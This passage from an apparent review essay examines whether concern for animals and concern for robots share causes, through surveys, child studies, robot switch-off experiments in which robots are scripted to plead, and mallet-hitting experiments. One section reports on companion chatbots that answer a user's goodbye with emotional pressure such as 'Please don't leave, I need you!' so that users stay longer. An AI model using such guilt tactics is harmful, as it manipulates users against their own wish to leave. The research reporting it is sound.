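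People who score high on anthropocentrism very likely care less about animals, because some of the statements used to measure it are about animals. One is that humans are superior to all other animals in every important respect. Another is that an animal or plant is valuable mainly for its usefulness to people, and anyone who agrees with that comes close to denying that animals matter for their own sake. So the US correlation of −.35 between anthropocentrism and care for robots is partly a correlation between low concern for animals and low concern for robots. In Japan the correlation is only −.04. The data are public, so a researcher could correlate the statements about animals with care for robots in each country.

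Animism could create a link in Japan that doesn't depend on ranking humans first. A person who feels sorry for an old coat may also feel sorry for a stray cat and a battered robot. But it isn't obvious that animists care more about animals than other people do. Somebody could be sentimental about possessions and indifferent to pigs, or could care about so many things that animals get no special concern. Animism would then raise concern for robots without raising concern for animals.

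Some rough arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that in both countries concern for animals correlates at .30 with empathic concern, at −.30 with anthropocentrism and at .30 with animism. The first figure is the one Amiot and Bastian found for closeness to animals, and the other two are invented. If nothing else connects the two concerns, multiplying each figure by the trait's coefficient in the table and adding up the products gives:

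US: (.30 × .32) + (−.30 × −.22) + (.30 × −.07) = .096 + .066 − .021 ≈ .14

Japan: (.30 × .25) + (−.30 × −.06) + (.30 × .19) = .075 + .018 + .057 = .15

The two countries have almost the same correlation for different reasons. In the US, anthropocentrism accounts for nearly half of the correlation, and animism slightly reduces it. In Japan, animism accounts for more than a third and anthropocentrism for about an eighth. If animism is unrelated to concern for animals, the correlation rises to .16 in the US and falls to .09 in Japan. Finding similar correlations in a survey of both countries therefore wouldn't show that the same traits explained them.

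Empathic concern is the largest contributor in both countries. Ikari and colleagues measured its link with concern for robots, which the studies in the previous section did not. Their simple correlations were .35 in the US and .29 in Japan. Multiplying these by Amiot and Bastian's .30 gives .11 and .09, about half the correlation of .20 that AIMS suggests. Perspective taking contributed much less, as it did for closeness to animals. Sympathy is therefore the best-supported shared cause so far. The main doubt is whether sympathetic people were objecting on the robot's behalf or simply disliked the bullies in the vignettes.

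### A chimpanzee, a robot and a cyborg in Poland

Polish researchers have studied anthropocentrism in more detail. (Ikari and colleagues mistakenly place some of this work in Italy.) *Barriers of Human and Nonhuman Agents' Integration in Positive Hybrid Systems* (Fortuna, Łysiak and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 364 people online and found that those with stronger anthropocentric beliefs had more negative attitudes to humanoid robots. Fear of AI itself and worry about its spread, for example into people's jobs, partly explained the link. This result is about general attitudes to robots rather than moral concern, but it suggests that anthropocentrism may affect attitudes to machines partly through fears that have no counterpart for animals, such as the fear of losing jobs.

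In a later set of studies, *The relationship between anthropocentric beliefs and the moral status*, Fortuna, Wróblewski and colleagues (2024) used the same measure of anthropocentrism for an animal and a robot. They described a chimpanzee called Sarah to 315 people, the humanoid robot Sophia to 215, and Neil Harbisson, an artist with an implant that turns colours into sound, to 202. Participants answered questions such as whether the individual has a right to life and freedom and should receive citizenship. People with stronger anthropocentric beliefs tended to give lower moral status to both the chimpanzee (r = −.17) and the robot (r = −.27).

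Each participant judged only one of the three, so the researchers couldn't correlate concern for the chimpanzee with concern for the robot. We can still estimate how much anthropocentrism would contribute to that correlation. Multiplying −.17 by −.27 gives about .05, a quarter of the .20 suggested by AIMS. Both links are negative, so anthropocentrism seems to shift the two concerns in the same direction, though weakly.

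Anthropocentrism may lower the moral status people give to the chimpanzee and the robot in somewhat different ways. More anthropocentric people were less willing to credit either Sarah, the chimpanzee, or Sophia, the robot, with a mind or a soul. Belief in a soul predicted the chimpanzee's moral status better than belief in a mind did (.38 against .17), while belief in a mind was the better predictor for the robot (.43 against .13). Once the researchers took both beliefs into account, anthropocentrism was no longer linked to the chimpanzee's status, but it still predicted lower status for the robot. Some people seem to have ruled out the robot without considering what it might think or feel. These figures come only from the roughly two thirds of participants who believe that minds and souls exist, and may not apply to the rest.

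Harbisson is human, and Fortuna and colleagues had predicted that people who put humans first would give him higher moral status. These people tended to give him lower status instead (r = −.29). Perhaps they saw the implant as making him less human. Or perhaps the scale partly measures discomfort with anything unfamiliar. If so, its links with the chimpanzee and the robot may have less to do with ranking humans above other beings than they appear to.

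### Children who judge animals and robots

Young children seem, on average, to care more about both animals and robots than adults do. We would expect this if a belief in human superiority lowers concern for both, and people absorb that belief as they grow up.

The evidence on animals comes mostly from dilemmas. American children aged 5 to 9 often chose to save two dogs rather than one person, whereas adults would save one person over even 100 dogs. Psychologists in Poland repeated the comparison with 170 children aged 6 to 9, using a toy railway and LEGO figures. The children chose whether to send a train towards humans or animals (dogs or chimpanzees), in groups of up to 50, and then decided who should get a snack. They put humans first less often than Polish adults did in both tasks.

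*Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, by Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, compared 415 children with 156 adults. Participants judged a boy, a humanoid robot and various controls, and in one experiment chose where to donate. Children generally thought that the robot had a mental life and moral standing. Older children were more likely to deny that it could feel, and they gave it less moral standing. An earlier conference paper on this research, *Developmental changes in perceived moral standing of robots*, reports that 116 children credited the robot with more mental life and vulnerability to harm than a toy bear. However, these experiments can't show how the same children felt about real animals.

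Sommer, Nielsen and colleagues (2019), in *Children’s perceptions of the moral worth of live agents, robots*, come closer to testing the link, because they asked the same children about animals and robots. Children aged 4 to 10 judged living, non-living and artificial things, including a child, a dog and robots. They thought it was as wrong to hurt the dog as to hurt the child, but worse to give away the child than the dog. They rated robots somewhere between people and ordinary objects. These are average ratings, so they can't show whether the children who cared more about the dog also cared more about the robots.

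There seems to be no published correlation between concern for animals and concern for robots within a single age group of children. Comparing children with adults is no substitute. Suppose a sample is half children and half adults, and the children score one standard deviation higher on both concerns, but the two concerns are completely unrelated among the children and among the adults. If d is the gap between the groups in standard deviations, the correlation in the whole sample is:

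r = d² / (4 + d²) = 1 / 5 = .20

Age alone could produce a correlation as large as the one AIMS suggests. Researchers using Sommer and colleagues' design to study covariation would have to compare children of the same age or control for age.

The two concerns also seem to decline for different reasons. The drop in robots' moral standing goes along with a growing belief that they can't feel. For animals, beliefs about feeling don't explain much. The Polish children who thought dogs and chimpanzees more capable of feeling were no less likely to put humans first, and the same was true of the adults. Adults presumably know that dogs feel pain but have learned to give it less weight.

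Attitudes to animals and robots may also change at different ages. The tendency to put humans before animals showed no clear change between the ages of 6 and 9 in Poland, or between 5 and 9 in the US, so most of the shift probably comes later. Attitudes to robots were already changing during childhood. Other psychologists found a conflicting pattern, in which children between 4 and 10 came to care about a wider range of beings, including animals, as they got older. But if children stop believing that robots feel years before they start ranking people far above dogs, there should be an age when many care a great deal about animals but not much about robots.

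## Does reluctance to switch off a robot show moral concern?

Most of the evidence so far comes from questionnaires, where people can express concern for a robot without giving anything up. In a switch-off experiment, people spend a few minutes with a real robot, and then the researchers ask or invite them to turn it off. Often the robot pleads with them not to. Some people hesitate and some refuse. Concern for the robot is one possible reason, but there are many others.

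### A robot cat that begged to stay on

Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, used the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a cat-like face that can look happy, surprised, angry or sad. Each participant teamed up with it for eight minutes to play Mastermind, a game of working out a hidden combination of colours. The robot made clever suggestions to some participants and poor ones to others. It also either asked kindly whether it could make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn.

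Participants had read that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever. After the game, the experimenter told them over a walkie-talkie to switch it off, and the robot immediately began to beg. They had to turn a dial, which slowed the robot's speech like that of the computer HAL in the film *2001*, and turning it back sped the speech up again. According to the original paper, participants were alone with the robot, nobody pressed them, and they were free to leave it on. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* instead reports that an observing scientist forced them to go through with it.

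All 38 participants included in the analysis turned the dial to "off". The study had 49 participants, but the researchers excluded seven because of a software error and four because of irregularities, such as one man who switched the robot off before anyone told him to. The table shows how many seconds the 38 took on average after the experimenter's instruction.

| | Robot insisted on its turn | Robot asked kindly |
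|---|---|---|
| Poor suggestions | 11.8 | 17.7 |
| Clever suggestions | 15.3 | 34.5 |

Both the robot's cleverness and its agreeableness significantly lengthened the delay. Turning the dial took only a second or two, so nearly all of the delay came before people started turning it. But only eight people met the clever and agreeable robot, and the 95% confidence interval for their average delay runs from about 15 to 54 seconds. Bartneck and colleagues advise great care with the results.

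The researchers interpret the delay as a measure of how alive the robot seemed, because someone who saw it as a mere machine would have had no reason to wait. That is an assumption, and their questionnaire didn't ask whether the robot seemed alive. The clock was already running while the robot begged, so people might have been waiting for it to finish speaking. Or they might have felt that they owed something to a partner that had helped them with the game. The researchers consider this last explanation, but argue that people wouldn't feel indebted to something that couldn't be hurt by being switched off. I'm not sure that's right, because some people thank cash machines without believing that they can be hurt.

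The robot begged in all four conditions, and every participant read the same warning about its memory, so the experiment can't show whether either made a difference. Bartneck later told Popular Science that people hesitate especially if a robot would lose its memory or personality. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

### A robot that was afraid of the dark

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of the plea itself in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*. They recruited 89 volunteers in Germany, almost all of them students, and could use data from 85. Each volunteer sat with Nao, a small humanoid robot, supposedly to help improve its ability to interact with people. For about ten minutes, the two planned a week of activities and then played a game of questions, such as whether the volunteer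 preferred pizza or pasta.

For half the volunteers, the robot was sociable. It joked, claimed to have once eaten a pizza as big as itself, and said it was looking forward to its birthday. For the others, it was polite but purely functional, confirming that it had recorded each answer. The experimenter then said over a loudspeaker that saving the data would take some time, and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." For half of each group, the robot then said, "Please do not switch me off!" and that it was scared the darkness would never lift.

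Thirteen of the 43 people who had heard the plea left the robot on (30%), compared with one of the 42 who hadn't (2%). Whether the robot had been sociable made no significant difference to the decision.

The table shows how long the other participants took to first try to switch the robot off. This time the clock started after the robot finished speaking, so listening to its plea didn't count as hesitation. The number of people timed in each condition can be inferred from the published averages.

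| Robot's manner | Plea? | People timed | Average delay (seconds) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociable | Yes | 16 | 6.19 | 4.61 |
| Sociable | No | 21 | 5.05 | 2.18 |
| Functional | Yes | 14 | 14.36 | 15.39 |
| Functional | No | 18 | 4.28 | 2.49 |

People waited longest when a functional robot pleaded, although the researchers had predicted the longest delay for a sociable robot that pleaded. The plea added only about a second for the sociable robot. The standard deviation of 15.39 suggests that a few people waited a very long time. In a group of 14, one person waiting a minute would have raised the average by about 3.5 seconds.

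This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that delay is a sign of concern. People liked the functional robot less, and it had shown no sign of an inner life until its plea. How much people liked the robot didn't explain how long they waited, though it did help explain how stressed they felt afterwards. Stress was slightly higher after a sociable robot, so the people who were more upset about switching off the robot weren't the ones who took longest. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the functional robot's plea puzzled people, who suddenly had to explain why a machine that had only recorded answers was now talking about its fears.

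The delay data also leave out the 14 people who never tried to switch the robot off. If anyone in the experiment had strong moral concern for the robot, they were probably among those 14.

### What the people who refused said

After the experiment, participants wrote down why they had switched the robot off or left it on. The researchers published only the reasons for leaving it on. Some of the 14 people who left it on gave more than one reason. Eight said they felt sorry for the robot because of its fear of the dark, and six didn't want to act against its will. Three said they had a free choice, two wondered whether the robot would keep interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised.

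The first two reasons are the best evidence of moral concern in any of these experiments. Between eight and 13 people, or 19% to 30% of those who heard the plea, must have given at least one of them. One man wrote that "as a good human you do not want to bring anything or anyone" into a state of fear. He seems to be thinking about both the robot's fear and what kind of person he is. The second concern is closer to Kant's argument against cruelty to animals.

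But people also feel sorry for characters in films without thinking it wrong to show the film. A simple test would be to ask participants whether it would be wrong for someone else to switch the robot off. Someone with moral concern for the robot should say yes, whereas someone who just found switching it off unpleasant might be glad to let another person do it.

The 85 participants rated their scruples about switching the robot off at an average of 39 on a scale from 1 to 101. The standard deviation was 36.5, so some people must have had hardly any scruples and others a great many. Since 71 of the participants tried to switch it off, some probably did so despite feeling bad about it.

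### Technical affinity and negative attitudes

Horstmann and colleagues also measured two traits: technical affinity, or enthusiasm for technology (one item is "I enjoy trying an electronic device"), and negative attitudes to robots, including fear and distrust (one item is "I would feel paranoid talking with a robot").

From the published regressions, we calculate that the plea added about 9 seconds for people whose negative attitudes were one standard deviation below average. For those one standard deviation above average, it added about 1 second, which wasn't significantly different from zero. Similarly, it added about 9 seconds for technology enthusiasts and 2 for people with little interest in technology. The difference between enthusiasts and the rest wasn't quite significant (p = .077), although the researchers counted their prediction as confirmed. Both traits had clearer effects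 on how much longer people waited after a functional interaction than after a sociable one.

These figures are about delay, and the paper doesn't report whether either trait predicted leaving the robot on.

The researchers think technology enthusiasts waited because the outburst fascinated them and they wanted to see what the robot would do next. Pauketat and Anthis's survey supports this explanation, since people with more affinity for technology showed hardly any more moral concern for AI than others did. If the enthusiasts in the switch-off experiment also cared no more than others, they probably hesitated longer out of curiosity. The comparison is rough, though, because the two studies used different scales and very different samples.

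### When the plea contradicts an instruction

In Horstmann and colleagues' experiment, participants could leave the robot on without disobeying anybody. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, instead told 106 Hungarian students at the start to turn Nao off when they had finished. As each student was about to do so, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

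The task was to find a path across a board of 21 tiles with pictures of landscapes. Some students were the robot's equals, and each guided the other. Others were in charge and guided the robot, and a third group just told the robot about an imaginary journey. The researchers expected people to give in more often to a robot that had been their equal.

They counted 35 students (33%) as leaving the robot on, close to the 30% who did so after a plea in the German experiment. The share was 34% among equals, 29% among those in charge and 36% in the third group, and these differences were not significant. But with only about 35 people in each group, the true gap between equals and those in charge could be from about 27 percentage points in the predicted direction to 16 in the opposite one.

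The 33% includes students who told the experimenter they didn't know what to do, so it isn't really a refusal rate. The experimenter then assured them that turning the robot off was safe and wouldn't harm it, and the published procedure implies that everyone eventually turned it off. This behaviour makes sense if the students were unsure whether they were about to hurt or break something, but it would be strange if they were determined to protect the robot.

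Relative status did affect how long students took to decide, which averaged 19.6 seconds. Those who had been in charge were quick to turn the robot off and slow to leave it on. Őrsi and colleagues infer that a request from a subordinate is easier to dismiss and harder to give in to. If so, a long delay may reflect sympathy for the robot in students who turned it off, but reluctance to take orders from it in students who left it on.

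There is only weak evidence that students' attitudes to robots were related to whether they turned the robot off. Those who turned it off did not differ significantly in negative attitudes from those who left it on (p = .388). The researchers then put 21 predictors into a regression, which didn't fit significantly better than chance, and tried versions with fewer predictors until they found the best one. In that version, people with more negative attitudes were more likely to turn the robot off (p = .033), but selecting a model this way makes its p-values overstate the evidence. The researchers write in their summary that positive attitudes made people more likely to leave the robot on, which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

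Tension and discomfort also predicted leaving the robot on. Each extra point of tension multiplied the odds by about 1.45. But students rated their tension afterwards, using statements such as "I was very unsure whether I should turn NAO off". Someone who has just told the experimenter that they don't know what to do will probably agree with such a statement, so the result is weak evidence of why they were unsure.

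In interviews after the experiment, 51 of the 106 students expressed surprise, 27 uncertainty and 26 fear, while ten dismissed Nao as just a robot. The coders identified 14 categories of feeling, none of which was pity or guilt. This suggests that pity wasn't what most students were thinking about, but it doesn't quite contradict the German results, because the interviews covered the whole encounter and the coding didn't focus on why people left the robot on.

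### What else could explain the reluctance?

The table lists the main explanations and a result that would favour each one. It also sorts the reasons given by the 14 Germans who left the robot on.

| Explanation | Result that would favour it | People who gave a matching reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moral concern | People who think the robot can suffer leave it on even at a cost to themselves, and think others should too | 8 (felt sorry for it) |
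| Politeness | People give in just as often to a robot's request that has nothing to do with its welfare | 6 (didn't want to act against its will), though this could also be moral concern |
| Surprise | The delay shrinks if people expect the plea or have heard it before | 1 |
| Curiosity | People talk to the robot while they wait, and switch it off once it starts repeating itself | 2 (wondered if it would go on interacting) |
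| Obedience to the experimenter | Refusals become rarer when the experimenter gives an order instead of a choice | 3 (had a free choice) |
| Fear of doing something wrong | People hesitate as long over an expensive machine that doesn't speak | 2 |
| Doubt about what switching off destroys | People hesitate less if they know that the robot will restart with its memory intact | None |

Surprise and curiosity can explain why people delayed, but they don't explain refusals well. A surprised person recovers after a few seconds and can then press the button. Curiosity could keep someone waiting longer, but only two people mentioned it. So the delays may mostly reflect surprise and curiosity, even if some refusals reflect concern.

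Politeness is harder to separate from concern. Horstmann and colleagues base their predictions on media equation theory, which holds that people automatically apply the rules of human interaction to machines that talk or respond. Ignoring a direct request is rude, so a person may comply without first considering whether the robot has any wishes to respect. To separate the two, a researcher could have the robot make a trivial request in the same frightened voice, such as asking the participant to leave a blue card on the table. If a third of people still ignored the experimenter's instruction to remove the card, we would not need moral concern to explain the switch-off results.

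Obedience has the opposite effect and may hide concern. Bartneck and colleagues' participants were told to switch the robot off, and all 38 did, although they had read that this would erase its memory forever. In the German experiment, people had a choice and much less reason to think the effect would be permanent, yet 30% of those who heard the plea declined. If concern for the robot determined what people did, we would expect more refusals when switching it off would erase its memory. However, the two experiments also used different robots and pleas, and with only 38 people, the true refusal rate in Bartneck's experiment could be as high as 9%.

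People can also obey an instruction while feeling bad about it. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which every participant followed instructions to give a robot the strongest available electric shock, even though they showed compassion for it. So switching off a robot doesn't show that a person didn't care about it.

Even in the German experiment, not all participants saw the offer as a free choice. On a scale from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice), they rated the announcement 2.92 on average. Those who took it as a request were in much the same position as the Hungarian students, and may have switched the robot off because they thought they were supposed to.

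Fear of doing something wrong probably had a modest effect. Only 36 of the 71 Germans who tried to switch Nao off managed it at the first attempt, and 11 needed help, so people had some reason to worry about handling it badly. In Hungary, six students said things like "I was afraid of ruining it." Horstmann and colleagues recommend a comparison with a non-interactive electronic device. If that device were also expensive, the comparison would show how much of the delay is ordinary caution with other people's equipment.

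Another possible explanation, which none of these experiments was designed to test, is that people respond to a character the robot depicts. *Social robots as depictions of social agents* considers why people talk to a robot as if it were a person or a pet while knowing that it is a mechanical artifact. A comparison with puppets may help explain this. When a puppet begs not to go back in its box, a spectator may play along and leave it out without thinking that the cloth and wood can suffer. Somebody who writes "I felt sorry for him" about Nao could likewise mean the character. Researchers could test this by asking the people who felt sorry whether they thought the machine was capable of fear.

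### Does switching off a robot hurt it?

Someone with a great deal of moral concern for robots might still switch one off without hesitation, just as a vet can sedate a dog and still care about it. People's willingness to switch off a robot is weak evidence of how much they care if they think of it as sleep, but much stronger evidence if they think of it as death.

How people interpret switching off a robot depends partly on how the robot moves. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 Israeli students sorted screws for about two minutes next to an industrial robotic arm that followed their movements as if interested. The researchers then asked them to press its power switch to prevent overheating. For half the students, all the motors cut out at once and the arm collapsed. For the others, the arm slowly folded into itself before the motors stopped.

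Of the 20 students who saw the arm collapse, 17 described it in negative terms, such as "dead" or "dying". Only three of the 20 who saw it fold did so, while the other 17 used neutral terms, such as "going to sleep". But the students who saw it fold rated the arm as more alive (3.09 out of 5, against 2.68) and more likeable. The students' reactions therefore seem to have depended more on what they thought had happened to the arm than on how alive they found it. If discomfort came simply from seeing a robot as alive, those who saw it fold should have been more uncomfortable.

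Oberlender and Erel didn't measure whether the students refused or hesitated to press the switch. The students saw the arm move only after pressing it, so the way it moved couldn't have made them hesitate. The researchers interviewed them immediately afterwards, and acknowledge that some may have given the answers they thought the interviewer wanted. Students could also describe the arm as looking dead without thinking that anybody had wronged it, just as people say that phones and car batteries die.

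Beliefs about minds may also matter. In *Switch off a Robot, Switch off a Mind?* (Spatola, 2019), a robot protested against being switched off while a human asked the participant to do it. According to Őrsi and colleagues, people who believed that mind and body are separate had more negative attitudes to robots and switched the robot off more often than people who saw the mind as a product of computation. Someone who thinks that no machine can have a mind has no reason to worry about switching one off, and many animal lovers could hold this view.

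### Deleting or leaving a chatbot

There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers asked people to shut down or delete a chatbot, though a small one would be easy to miss. The closest evidence comes from research on saying goodbye to companion chatbots. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes how some of these chatbots respond to a farewell with emotional pressure, such as by saying "Please don’t leave, I need you!" or carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. The researchers identified six such tactics, and five of the six companies they studied used them. With every tactic, people stayed longer and exchanged more messages than in the control conditions.

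Closing a chat window destroys nothing, so this research shows that a plea can delay people even when leaving does the machine no harm. Users reported guilt but also anger, and some found the more aggressive responses creepy. An angry user who stays to argue would look the same in the data as one who stays out of sympathy. This strengthens the case that some of the hesitation over switching off robots comes from politeness or irritation, although a user who feels guilty about leaving may briefly believe that the chatbot will miss them.

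People understand the loss of a companion chatbot in different ways. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that users mentally separate their companion from the technical system that runs it. Some therefore see the companion as intact but held back by the company, rather than changed by a model update. Those who believe the loss is reversible keep trying to fix it, while those who see it as final look back on the relationship and come to accept that it is over. An experimenter who asked users to "delete" a chatbot would need to find out whether they thought they were deleting an app, a record of conversations or somebody they knew.

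People can grieve over a chatbot because of what they themselves have lost, without feeling moral concern for it or thinking that anything bad has happened to it. In *Technically Love* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts about romantic relationships with AI, some users described extreme distress after separation from their AI partners. Other posts come closer to moral concern. Several users wondered whether they had done something morally wrong. Some worries were about abusing the bot, while others, such as infidelity, were about wronging a human partner. In a few posts, users condemned others for sexual or violent roleplay. The people who write such posts are a small and unusual group, so the posts don't show how common these worries are.

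### No measure of attitudes to animals

None of the four switch-off experiments with published results described here in detail measured participants' attitudes to animals. Horstmann and colleagues gave volunteers many questionnaires, on subjects from anxiety and stress to the need to belong, but none on animals. Bartneck and colleagues asked mostly about the game and the robot, and the Hungarian and Israeli researchers measured attitudes to robots. We therefore can't tell whether the 13 Germans who gave in to Nao's plea cared more about animals than the other participants did.

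A researcher could fill this gap by giving participants the six-item Speciesism Scale a few days before they meet the robot. If the people who leave it on are mostly being polite, their scores should resemble everyone else's. If they are acting on a general concern for beings that might suffer, they should score as less speciesist than the others, especially those who believe the robot could really be afraid.

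The experiment would have to be much larger than any of these. Suppose that concern for animals correlates at .20 with people's underlying reluctance to switch off a robot, in line with the AIMS estimates, and that a third of participants leave it on. Recording only whether they switch the robot off, rather than how reluctant they are, would reduce the correlation to about .15. Researchers would need about 330 participants who hear the plea to have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation, compared with 43 in Germany and 106 in Hungary.

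## Does hesitating to hit a robot show empathy?

Switching off a robot can seem like putting it to sleep, but hitting it with a mallet is harder to see as harmless. Some researchers have therefore asked people to hit a robot and timed how long they hesitated. One of these experiments also measured empathic concern, or sympathy, which is so far the best-supported shared cause of concern for animals and robots.

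### A toy robot called Frank

For *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) recruited 101 people aged 18 to 57 through university mailing lists. Each participant watched a Hexbug Nano, a small toy robot that looks and moves like an insect. The experimenter then placed it on a hidden magnet that held it still, brought out a mallet and told the participant to hit it. Participants knew they could stop at any time, but not that they would be told to hit anything.

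Some participants watched the robot scuttle about, and others saw it stay still. Some in each group then read a story about it, and the rest read nothing. In one story, the robot was Frank, who was friendly, easily distracted and fond of the colour red. In the other, it was "this object", which had got out of the building a week earlier and had behaved oddly since. Each of the six combinations had 16 to 18 participants.

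The clock started when the instruction ended. It restarted if someone asked a question because they had misheard, but not if they asked whether the blow would hurt the robot. The researchers scored a refusal as one second longer than the longest delay in the experiment. Darling and colleagues don't say how many people refused. The table shows the average delays in seconds, with the two stories combined.

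| | Story | No story |
|---|---|---|
| Robot had moved | 5.05 | 4.44 |
| Robot had stayed still | 6.45 | 2.58 |

Stories clearly lengthened the delay only for the robot that stayed still. Across moving and still robots, people waited 5.44 seconds before hitting the robot called Frank and 6.06 seconds before hitting the "object" with a history, compared with 3.53 seconds without a story. Both differences were barely significant in one-tailed tests, which check only whether a story lengthens the delay. Two-tailed tests would give p-values of about .09, above the usual .05 cutoff for significance.

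Movement made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected it to. They suggest that some participants disliked insects, and that the robot's simple movements may have disappointed people who had just read about its personality.

### Did more empathic people wait longer?

The half of the participants with higher empathic concern waited 6.39 seconds on average before hitting the robot, and the other half waited 3.55 (p < .005). Waiting time did not differ significantly with two other kinds of empathy, the tendency to identify with fictional characters and the tendency to become distressed when others suffer.

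This comparison pools all six conditions, so it doesn't show that empathic concern mattered in each of them. Darling and colleagues report separate correlations only for the robot that stayed still, where the stories had made the most difference. For that robot, empathic concern correlated with the delay at .37 among people who had read a story and at −.12 among those who hadn't.

Only about 34 people read a story about the motionless robot, and about 17 saw it without one. The 95% confidence intervals for the correlation between empathic concern and hesitation are therefore wide, roughly .03 to .63 with a story and −.57 to .38 without. The researchers found a significant interaction between stories and empathic concern (p < .044), but comparing the two correlations directly gives a p-value of about .11. The relation may depend on a story, but the evidence for that is weak.

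In an interview with Lalji, *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*, Darling said that highly empathic people didn't much care about the bare object but "responded hugely" once it had a name and a backstory. She was more cautious in Science Friday's *How Strong Is The Human-Robot Bond?*, calling the study "just a little experiment" that may indicate a link. That description fits the data better. The name doesn't seem to have been necessary, since people hesitated about as long after a story about an unnamed object as after the story about Frank.

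The correlation of .37 is close to the ones Ikari and colleagues found between empathic concern and care for robots, even though they used written vignettes rather than a real robot.

Darling and colleagues also use the link with empathy to argue against the idea that people hesitated only because the robot seemed valuable. If that were the reason, they point out, there would be no obvious reason for empathic people to hesitate more. This is a good argument against the idea that people were worried about money, but a weaker one against the idea that they were worried about upsetting someone. The story says Frank has lived at the lab for months, so a sympathetic reader might well assume that somebody there is fond of him, and hesitate for that person's sake.

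The order of the tasks may also have affected the results, because participants answered the empathy questions after being told to hit the robot. Someone who has just hesitated to hit a toy may think of themselves as more compassionate than they did before. The researchers assume that the order didn't affect the answers, because the questions are about a stable trait.

### What people said after agreeing to hit Pepper

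Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, asked people directly why they had hesitated. The participants, who lived in Glasgow, spent about ten minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall. They drew it, watched it pretend to play the saxophone, and answered its questions about what to put on a shopping list.

Later, the experimenter put the robot in stand-by mode, so that its head drooped, and gave the participant safety goggles and a metal mallet. She explained that the robot was "shatterproof", meaning it would break safely and be easy to repair, and asked for one hard hit on the head. If people protested, she said it was just part of the experiment, and she counted three protests as a refusal. Nobody hit Pepper, because breaking it would have been too expensive and wasteful. The experimenter stopped people once they stood up, and the delay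 was how long they took to stand up.

In Riddoch's doctoral thesis, *Human—Robot Companionship* (2021), 74 people agreed to hit the robot and three refused. The refusal rate was 4%, compared with 30% when Horstmann and colleagues' robot pleaded not to be switched off. But Horstmann's German participants had a choice, and Riddoch's robot, Pepper, neither pleaded nor seemed to be awake.

Most people stood up within 25 seconds. The original experiment tested whether people would like Pepper more if its lights flashed in time with their heartbeat, which made no significant difference. The average delay was 14.75 seconds with the lights in time and 18.50 seconds with them out of time. All three people who refused were in the out-of-time group, and Riddoch scored each refusal as a 101-second delay. Without them, that group's average falls to about 11 seconds, so the average delay depends heavily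 on how researchers score a refusal.

The interviews covered 65 people aged 18 to 83. The table lists some of the thoughts and feelings they described, and one person could mention several.

| What people mentioned | People | Does it suggest concern for the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Having to take in an unexpected task | 30 | No |
| Dislike of destroying property | 30 | No |
| The robot's cost | 25 | No |
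| Waste | 19 | No |
| The weight of the mallet, or doubt that it was real | 18 | No |
| A connection with the robot | 16 | Possibly |
| Fear that the robot would react | 13 | Mostly not, though one person hoped it was off because it might feel pain |
| An unfair difference in power | 9 | Probably |
| The robot had done nothing to deserve it | 5 | Probably |

Between 9 and 14 people, or 14% to 22%, gave at least one of the last two reasons. Some of those who described a difference in power compared hitting Pepper to hitting an animal. Two mentioned a puppy, two a pet and two an animal in general. Five mentioned a child. They meant that Pepper was vulnerable and couldn't fight back, rather than that it looked like an animal. This suggests that a few people judged the robot by the same standard as an animal, but we don't know whether they cared more about animals than the other participants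 did.

A larger group, 33 of the 65, spoke of Pepper as a social presence or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain. This category is too broad to count as evidence of concern, because it groups someone who calls the robot "she" with someone who thinks it can suffer.

Cost is a more serious problem for the Pepper experiment than for the Hexbug experiment, because the Hexbug is a small toy that Darling and colleagues gave participants as payment. So the interviews don't show that people hesitated to hit Frank because they were worried about money. Confusion could affect both experiments, though, because in each the experimenter suddenly asked people to attack a robot they had been calmly watching or describing.

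### How obedience hides reluctance

Of the 65 people interviewed, 37 said they hadn't wanted to hit Pepper but had agreed because they thought it was an essential part of the experiment. One said they would have refused if a friend had asked them to hit a robot at home. Only two people explicitly mentioned the power of authority, but others didn't want to spoil the research, and one didn't want to be rude. Seven people had no problem with the request, and five were excited about smashing something.

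A person who hated the idea could therefore stand up as quickly as someone who was looking forward to it. All 25 people who worried about cost also agreed to hit the robot, so their reluctance didn't show in whether they obeyed either. When the experimenter called off the blow, 31 people said they were relieved, but they may have been glad for the robot or glad not to have broken something expensive.

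The interview answers may be inaccurate. When participants explained themselves, they already knew that the request had been a trick, and some felt embarrassed at having agreed. A person may also not know why they hesitated for eight seconds. The table is therefore better evidence that people had many different reasons than of how common each reason was.

### When is a delay a valid measure?

A measure has construct validity if differences in people's scores reflect differences in the trait it is meant to measure. Researchers usually check that scores correlate with other measures of the same trait and do not depend on other traits that could produce the same behaviour. If hesitation measures empathy, people with more empathic concern should wait longer before hitting the robot, while people who are merely thrifty, confused or careful with other people's property should not.

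Darling and colleagues provide some evidence that delays rise with empathy. But they didn't measure thrift, confusion or care with property, and the Glasgow interviews suggest that these matter a great deal, at least for an expensive robot. Two people independently timed the Hexbug delays in which a participant had asked a question, and they agreed almost perfectly. Their agreement shows that the timing was reliable, but it doesn't show why the participants waited.

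Some simple arithmetic shows how much damage an impure measure can do. Suppose that four unrelated influences contribute equally to differences in delay: concern for the robot, worry about cost, dislike of waste, and the time people need to understand the task. Each then accounts for a quarter of the variation and correlates with the delay at √.25 = .50. If concern for animals correlates at .20 with concern for the robot and isn't related to the other three influences, its correlation with the delay is:

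r = .20 × .50 = .10

Researchers would need about 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .10, and about 190 for a correlation of .20. A small experiment would probably miss the correlation between concern for animals and concern for robots, even though it exists.
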